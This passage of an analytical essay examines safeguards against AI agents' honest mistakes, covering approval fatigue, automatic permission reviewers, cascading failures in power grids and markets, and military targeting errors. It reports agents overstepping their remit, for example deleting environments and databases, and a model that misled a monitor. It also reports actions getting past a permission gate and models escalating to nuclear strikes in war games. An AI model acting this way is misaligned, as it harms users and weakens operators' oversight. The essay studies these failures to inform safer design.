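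Anthropic used this study to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Yan got better results from 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. They had good reason to pay attention because more than a third of the requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's study. As agents improve, dangerous requests should become rarer, and people will have even less reason to read each one.

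Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions, and about 60% of these actions went through.

Approval requests can also fail to show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Even a careful reader might have approved the harmless-sounding command that emptied a website's database.

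Many people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they hadn't stopped watching. But interrupting helps only if the damage happens slowly enough for someone to step in, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

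Asking for approval less often might work better. If an agent needed approval only for irreversible actions, and those really were 0.8% of the total, a person would see eight requests per 1,000 actions and might read each one properly. Someone would still have to identify which actions are irreversible.

### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's automatic check is meant to do the same job as a human reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes" among the dangers the check should catch, meaning cases where the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by thinking that a shared resource is only for testing. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewing model. This is sensible, because Mythos 5's talk of simulations badly misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

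An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on much harder cases, where the instructions deliberately left the scope or risk of the task unclear, and the early version missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model. Anthropic had exempted edits to files within a project, and agents could use such edits to get the same effect as a dangerous command. The model also missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did review.

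Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's systems. Missing context also causes many honest mistakes. If nothing in the conversation shows that a database is live, the check may make the same mistake as the agent.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. They don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees. A shield can offer them as long as its limits and its model of the world are right.

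### When several layers fail together

Layers of safeguards, like panels of AI checkers, multiply protection only if they fail independently. Anthropic's study allows a rough test of this for a human tester paired with an automatic check. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so together they would have missed 110. If their failures had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, leaving 100. The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people to spot too.

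No tester reviewed commands that the automatic check had already approved, and a person who knows that software has approved a command may look at it even less carefully. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate parts without evidence that the parts fail independently.

Safeguards against honest mistakes can easily fail together when they rely on the same information. Suppose the maintenance record leaves out one worn line in every 100. The agent, a reviewing model and an engineer could all read the record perfectly and still miss that line. A temperature sensor that caught only half of the omitted lines would reduce the misses to one worn line in 200. A power company choosing another safeguard should therefore consider both the safeguard's accuracy and where its information comes from.

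### The cost in speed

Safeguards take time and money, and saving time is often why people gave the agent authority. Google's cooling system originally only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without it. The direct control system replaced human vetting of each action with automatic limits.

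Shields have drawbacks too. Hobbs and colleagues note that runtime assurance adds expense, complexity and more parts that can fail, and advise against it where a simple controller would do. But once engineers have built a shield, it can check an action without making anyone wait.

If a safeguard interrupts people too often, they may turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests led Codex users to give the agent full access or to write very broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python". Uber's engineers similarly switched off their car's emergency braking. A looser safeguard can therefore protect people better if they would disable a stricter one.

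Automatic review greatly reduces interruptions. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, the old system would have required human approval for 720, while the new one required it for three. Anthropic says business customers who use its automatic check produce about 25% more code changes, although those teams may have been more productive anyway.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. A company that follows this advice will need to keep such reviews rare and give its reviewers time to investigate. Otherwise the reviewers may soon approve dangerous commands as readily as the testers did.

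## Errors in infrastructure and financial markets

On a power grid or a stock exchange, an agent's mistake can spread to equipment and companies that the agent has no access to. For example, four identical parallel power lines might each carry 75 megawatts and have a capacity of 100. If a small error by the agent disables one line, the other three pick up its load, reach 100 megawatts each and hold. If each line had been carrying 80, the same error would leave the other three carrying about 107 each, so they would fail too and the whole supply would be lost.

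Researchers who study blackouts often use a simple model of this. If every failure causes R further failures on average, a single failure leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

failures, provided R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. An agent could push R up while doing its job well. If its operators told it to save money, it might run every line closer to its limit, and the next error by anyone would then spread further.

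### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix a mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that accidents there were unavoidable.

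He developed the idea from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. Another instrument indicated that there was too much water, so the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

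A recent Microsoft failure also fits Perrow's account. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the Exchange Online email service went down for nearly a day on November 12, 2026, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect coincided with three ordinary conditions: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three. When they stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed the traffic. Lacsina, in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*, reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers became unresponsive. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read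 It*, reports that Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

Perrow was skeptical of adding more safety devices, because each one brings new parts and new interactions. He also argued that tight coupling calls for strict procedures and central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their judgment, and that it is hard for an organization to have both.

### Organizations that rarely fail

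In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that, according to Perrow's account, should have had frequent disasters but didn't. These *high-reliability organizations* included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The researchers found that carriers partly escape the manager's dilemma by changing how they make decisions. In routine work, orders come down through the ranks. When flight operations get busy, the person who knows most about a problem deals with it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own errors without expecting punishment.

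The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, some of which the safety systems had helped cause, and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow's theory. The carriers show that good organization can prevent many accidents, but Sagan's evidence suggests it can't be relied on to prevent all of them.

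AI agents could adopt some of the habits of aircraft carrier crews. They don't get tired, and an operator can require them to log everything they do. But much of a carrier's safety comes from having many people with different views of the same deck. Copies of one model that read the same data would tend to make the same errors, so replacing a crew with them could remove the person who notices that something is wrong.

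### The 2003 blackout

No AI agent was involved in the blackout that hit the northeastern United States and Ontario on August 14, 2003. It began in Ohio, in the territory of a utility called FirstEnergy, and took almost two hours to develop:

- **2:14 p.m.** A software fault disabled the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room. The operators didn't notice, because a screen without new alarms looks the same as a quiet afternoon.
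- **2:54 p.m.** The backup server failed as well. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked.
- **3:05 p.m.** A high-voltage line sagged into a tree and shut down. It was carrying only 44% of its rated load.
- **3:32 and 3:41 p.m.** Two more lines touched trees and shut down, at 88% and 93% of their rated loads. Smaller lines nearby took on more power and began to fail.
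- **4:05 p.m.** Another major line, Sammis–Star, overloaded and shut down. After this the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them.
- **4:13 p.m.** More than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and at least 50 million people had no power.

The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and researchers later linked it to almost 100 deaths.

The first three lines failed below their rated loads because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. They resemble the worn line in DeepMind's example. A shield that enforced rated loads would have allowed the loads on all three.

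Operators at neighboring utilities phoned FirstEnergy to ask about the problems they were seeing, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their alarms, which were silent. An agent might have done better by comparing the phone calls with the line readings and noticing the contradiction within seconds.

The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05, about an hour after the first line touched a tree, could have prevented it. That would have meant deliberately blacking out part of Ohio to protect 50 million people. An agent with the authority to do that in time could also do it by mistake when the grid was working normally.

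Once the cascade began, *protective relays* did the most to limit the damage. These devices disconnect a line or generator in a fraction of a second. Each disconnection spread the outage by moving power onto other lines, but the relays also kept most of the equipment from burning out, so most customers had power again within two days.

### One update, 8.5 million crashes

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. No AI agent was responsible. The update required CrowdStrike's software to read 21 pieces of information, but the software had only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because the checker was also designed for 21 pieces.

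CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

CrowdStrike sent the error directly to all the computers, so the failure didn't have to spread from one to the next. It released new versions of its program in stages but sent this kind of update to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of those computers and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates. An agent that publishes updates could make the same mistake, and stages would limit the damage as long as the agent couldn't skip them.

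### Agents on power grids

The language models that grid researchers describe in 2026 mostly advise operators. The electricity research institute EPRI (2026) offers a tool, aLLarMa, that ranks alarms by urgency and answers questions about them in plain English. The US energy laboratory NLR describes control-room tools that give operators real-time guidance and take over repetitive work. Grid-Agent is closer to an agent with authority because it plans corrections, but it can plan them without permission to carry them out on a live grid.

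Advice can do harm too. OATI, which sells software to grid operators, warns in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that "a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage". If an alarm assistant put the one important alarm at the bottom of its list, the operators would be almost as badly off as FirstEnergy's were in 2003.

Official advice is to keep language models away from direct control of the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water plants. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Their reasons are close to Perrow's. They expect AI to make systems more complex and to couple actions more tightly, which raises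 the risk of cascading failures, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA and its partners recommend keeping a person involved in active control, checking AI output against separate sensors, and being able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills that manual operation requires. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for the AI system to use, without giving the system lasting access to the network, which would prevent an agent that misjudges a power line from switching it.

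The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and agencies from other countries. According to TechInformed, it advises organizations to start with low-risk tasks and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Some organizations may already be using agents for more than low-risk tasks, since CISA (2026) said in its announcement that agents are increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

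### Cloud outages and coding agents

Cloud companies have gone further than power companies in letting agents change live systems. In December 2025, some Amazon Web Services customers could not use Cost Explorer, which shows what they are spending. The Financial Times blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to WIXX, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

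Amazon disputes this, saying that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Amazon says Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. But The Decoder quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times about at least two outages after engineers let an agent work without intervention, and who called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected its cloud business.

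The two accounts of the December outage could both be true. Kiro could have deleted the environment and the access controls could still have been at fault, because a misconfigured role can give an agent more authority than anyone intended. Neither account explains what Kiro believed it was deleting, so the case can't be counted as a clear honest mistake. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

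A second dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). An internal note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and denied introducing new approval rules for work with AI tools. If Amazon's account is right, the tool made an honest mistake by relying on an out-of-date record, but a person acted on its advice.

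*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. The figure is weak evidence about agents with authority, since people may have reviewed and released much of that code. It also isn't a rate of outages per change, so it can't be compared with the rate for code that people write.

AI can also cause outages by giving people more work than they can do carefully. Several large banks, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages in the week of Microsoft's email failure in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried repairs to security flaws found by AI had caused the outages. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed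 about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, says in *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) that AI can find a flaw in seconds but "may not know what else breaks when you fix it".

This explanation doesn't cover the whole week. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) considers the outages probably unconnected. Deutscher traces the aviation agency's failure, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, to a router problem in Arkansas. Where rushed repairs were to blame, people approved the changes faster than they could test them.

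Some engineers now want agents to make such repairs themselves. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, discusses a proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) to let agents respond first when something breaks and call a person only if they can't fix it. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that an agent could misunderstand a complex failure and make it worse by trying to repair it. People who then got involved would have to understand the original fault and everything the agent had done since, perhaps while it was still making changes.

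In a case like this, an agent can easily act before a person can stop it, but a limit already in place works however fast the agent is. Amazon's division of its cloud into regions probably helped keep the Cost Explorer outage small, and would have done so at any speed Kiro worked. Relays also act much faster than a language model, but they protect equipment, so they won't stop an agent from blacking out a city with orders that keep every line within its operating limits. A cap on how many districts the agent can disconnect would prevent a blackout of that size.

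### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have had longer to learn how much money a fast program can lose. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program responsible followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent.

Knight's new software for its eight order-sending servers reused an on-off setting that had once started Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of the servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the setting started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

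Power Peg broke a customer's order into small orders and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, so Power Peg never stopped. In response to 212 customer orders, it made about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth roughly $6.65 billion, about half of them bets that prices would rise and half bets that they would fall.

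An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then the engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This started Power Peg on those servers as well and increased the losses. The engineers made an honest mistake under pressure, very similar to the failed repairs that Hochstein fears agents could make.

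Knight had a $2 million ceiling on the account that collected the unwanted positions. The ceiling could have helped, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would block orders. At the average rate that positions accumulated that morning, the account would have reached the ceiling in about a second. Investors rescued Knight within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

### The flash crash

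On May 6, 2010, US stock indexes fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. At one point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. US market regulators traced much of the fall to a single automated sale.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule is normally reasonable because heavy trading usually means there are many willing buyers. But high-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The rising volume made the program sell faster, although few new buyers had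 arrived.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price began to recover. By then many firms had stopped trading individual stocks because they no longer trusted the prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

The cause is still disputed. The futures exchange argued that the sale was too small a part of the market to explain the fall, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that US prosecutors said had contributed. But if the regulators are right about the program, it failed as an honest agent with a false belief would, by pursuing its user's goal with a measure that no longer indicated what its designers thought it did.

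### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. In 2010, the Dow had to fall 10% to stop the whole US stock market, and the flash crash didn't quite reach that threshold. Exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. For most large stocks, exchanges also reject trades more than 5% away from the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, they pause trading in the stock for five minutes.

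Trading pauses can also cause confusion. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then found it hard to value funds when they couldn't trade some of the stocks inside them. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between safety devices.

A *kill switch* cancels one firm's open orders and blocks new ones while everyone else goes on trading. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A US rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them and to block those that exceed set limits or look like errors. Knight was the first firm the Securities and Exchange Commission penalized under this rule.

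A case at Citigroup in May 2022 shows both the value of automatic limits and how easily people ignore warnings. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that began selling it in pieces, and the trader canceled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion. A pop-up had contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest.

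A person has to decide to use a kill switch, and an agent may do a lot of damage before then. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm would lose about $50 million if a supervisor took five minutes to notice a problem, understand it and press the switch. An automatic limit on positions acts in less than a second but, like all automatic safeguards, it works only if someone sets it correctly and connects it.

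### Trading and payment agents

Financial regulators worry that AI will lead many firms to make the same mistake at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them, which would be misalignment rather than an honest mistake.

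There isn't much data on how close this is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and had trouble getting comparable information. It paid particular attention to banks' dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. In a survey British regulators published in 2024, firms said only 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. Agents have improved a lot since, so the figure may well be out of date.

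Some early experiments are encouraging. In a 2025 working paper for the US Federal Reserve, Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic experiments on herd behavior with language models in place of people. The models were less likely than people to follow other traders and more likely to rely on their own information, although they followed others more when the researchers told them to maximize profit. But each trader in these experiments receives private information. Real companies may give copies of the same model the same news, and then copies that each rely on their own information would all make the same trade.

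In 2025 research for the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested a ChatGPT model as a payment agent, asking it to manage a bank's cash in simulated situations where money was short. It kept reserves for urgent payments and made recommendations much like those of a cautious human manager. The researchers tried only a handful of situations, so the test shows that the model could do the job but not how often it would make a rare, expensive error.

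Documented losses by language-model agents are small so far. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and the other four had lost between 30% and 63%. Most of these losses look like the failure of competence in Carlsmith's stock market example. The models couldn't lose more than their accounts held, which limited the damage much more reliably than their judgment did.

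Stock markets are fairly well defended against a fast agent because circuit breakers and position limits also work automatically. Payments are more exposed. The two US instant-payment networks, RTP and FedNow, run day and night, settle in seconds and allow payments of up to $10 million, which the sender can't simply cancel. Bank deposits have no circuit breaker either. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly by phone and computer, and the bank couldn't get enough emergency funding in time to survive.

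Suppose thousands of companies let agents manage their cash, and a false report says that a sound bank is about to fail. Each agent that believed the report would be protecting its owner by moving the money, but together they could empty the bank overnight, before its managers could deny the report. A company could prevent its own agent from joining in by capping how much the agent can transfer in a day without approval. But a treasurer who thought the report might be true would have a strong reason to approve the transfer.

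## Errors in military decisions

A commander may have to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft before knowing if it is hostile. Waiting to check may get the commander's own troops killed, but firing at once may kill friendly forces.

Google DeepMind singled out military use because of its extreme stakes and competitive pressure. A power company loses some money if it waits another year before giving an agent control of its grid, but an army that waits may lose a war, or fear that it will.

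### Why rivals deploy systems they don't fully trust

Suppose two rival armies each have a 50% chance of winning a war. Either could hand its targeting to a fast AI system that has a 2% chance of making a disastrous error. If only one army does so, its chance of winning rises to 70% and its rival's falls to 30%. Each army therefore has a strong reason to deploy the system, whatever the other does. If both deploy it, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but there is about a 4% chance that at least one system will make a disastrous error. Both would be better off if neither deployed it, but each would need a way to check that the other hadn't.

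US leaders have described AI's speed as a military advantage. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, a month before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools were helping leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react.

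Speed may be less of an advantage than commanders think. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly used up, yet the war was still going on in late November. But the pressure to deploy depends on what commanders believe about speed, whether or not they are right.

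### Haste and deception

The deferral rule depends on what is lost by asking. In an office that is a few dollars, but soldiers under missile attack could die because of the delay.

Suppose a ten-person air-defense crew detects an approaching object. If it is a missile and they wait, all ten die, and if it is a friendly aircraft and they fire, its crew of two die. To minimize expected deaths, they should fire whenever the chance that it is a missile is above one in six. When the chance is just above that threshold, about five out of six objects they shoot down would be friendly aircraft. An AI agent that applied the rule perfectly would make the same errors, and the only remedy would be better information or more time.

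An enemy also tries to make an agent's information worse. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tested the system by trying to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

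An enemy can mislead a targeting system without breaking into it, for example by placing a decoy in a field. This weakens DeepMind's argument that defenses against adversaries will also stop mistakes. An enemy who finds a trick that works can also reuse it against every copy of the system, so the errors won't be rare or independent.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot used fixed rules to classify objects on its radar by their speed, height and path, so it wasn't an AI agent in the modern sense. Depending on its settings, it either recommended a launch or fired by itself.

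On the night of March 22–23, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes:

- The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed.
- The rules for recognizing this kind of missile were very broad. They covered missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had.
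- The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't easily compare what they saw with the wider picture.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

A Patriot crew mistakenly shot down a Tornado, killing both men aboard. Two days later, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt in the second incident.

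On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. According to Scharre's earlier book *Army of None* (2018), a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, which the officer hadn't expected.

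In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose a system recognizes every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It will raise about four false alarms for each real one, so only 20% of its alarms will be right. For 99% to be right, it could mistake only about one friendly flight in 400,000 for a missile.

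Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights, far fewer than one in 1,000, although many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a battery. Yet two of the 11 targets in this count, or 18%, were friendly. When real threats are rare, an error rate that would look excellent on a benchmark can still be unacceptable.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 182, according to the television station KEYT. US officials have confirmed to several news organizations that the United States was involved, and Bloomberg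 Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) describes the missile as a Tomahawk.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

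US databases still listed the site of the Minab school as military. Officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's inquiry, and Chennamkulath (2026) summarizes their account in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*: at least some analysts had noticed signs of civilian use, including separate entrances and a playground, but nobody added this to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, similarly describes an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that didn't exchange information.

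The role of AI is less clear. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets and weapons. With its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by EconoTimes. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but the article lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

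Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Comparing old and new satellite photos of the site would have revealed the changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. Without one, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

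Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, while The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

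The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it hadn't released them by November 26. KEYT reports that Central Command received an independent investigation's findings in April. Cooper said in May that the full inquiry was "coming to an end", and members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official told KEYT that the delay arose because failures going back years needed further investigation.

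### An error that passes through a human decision

Maven's role at Minab was to support decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final one, so this isn't a case of an AI agent with authority making an honest mistake. If the press accounts are right, a false database entry went uncorrected, and the human approval was nominal because the person who gave it had no information that could have exposed the error.

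A planner working without AI from the same database might have chosen the same building. AI may have made the error more likely to go unnoticed by increasing the number of targets. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, and people tend to check less when they are used to relying on an automated system. But planners presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent on the school. Within a month the number of targets had reached 13,000. If one target in 1,000 had a similarly outdated record, that would mean 13 strikes on the wrong kind of place.

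"Mistake" may also understate the fault of the people and institutions involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If someone disregarded a warning about the school, that would be closer to recklessness, even if the person who approved the strike sincerely believed the target was military.

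Human judgment without AI isn't very safe either. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. An AI system that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers. In Minab, an AI system that searched for the school's name might have found its website. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up an old kind of error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption.

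### War games with language models

Minab was a terrible loss, but it falls far below DeepMind's threshold for severe harm. A military mistake would most plausibly reach that threshold by starting or widening a war, especially a nuclear one. Researchers can't test this directly, so they have language models play war games.

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries, while another model described the consequences. They ran three scenarios ten times with each model, or 150 games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the results. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study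 found similar results with 12 newer models.

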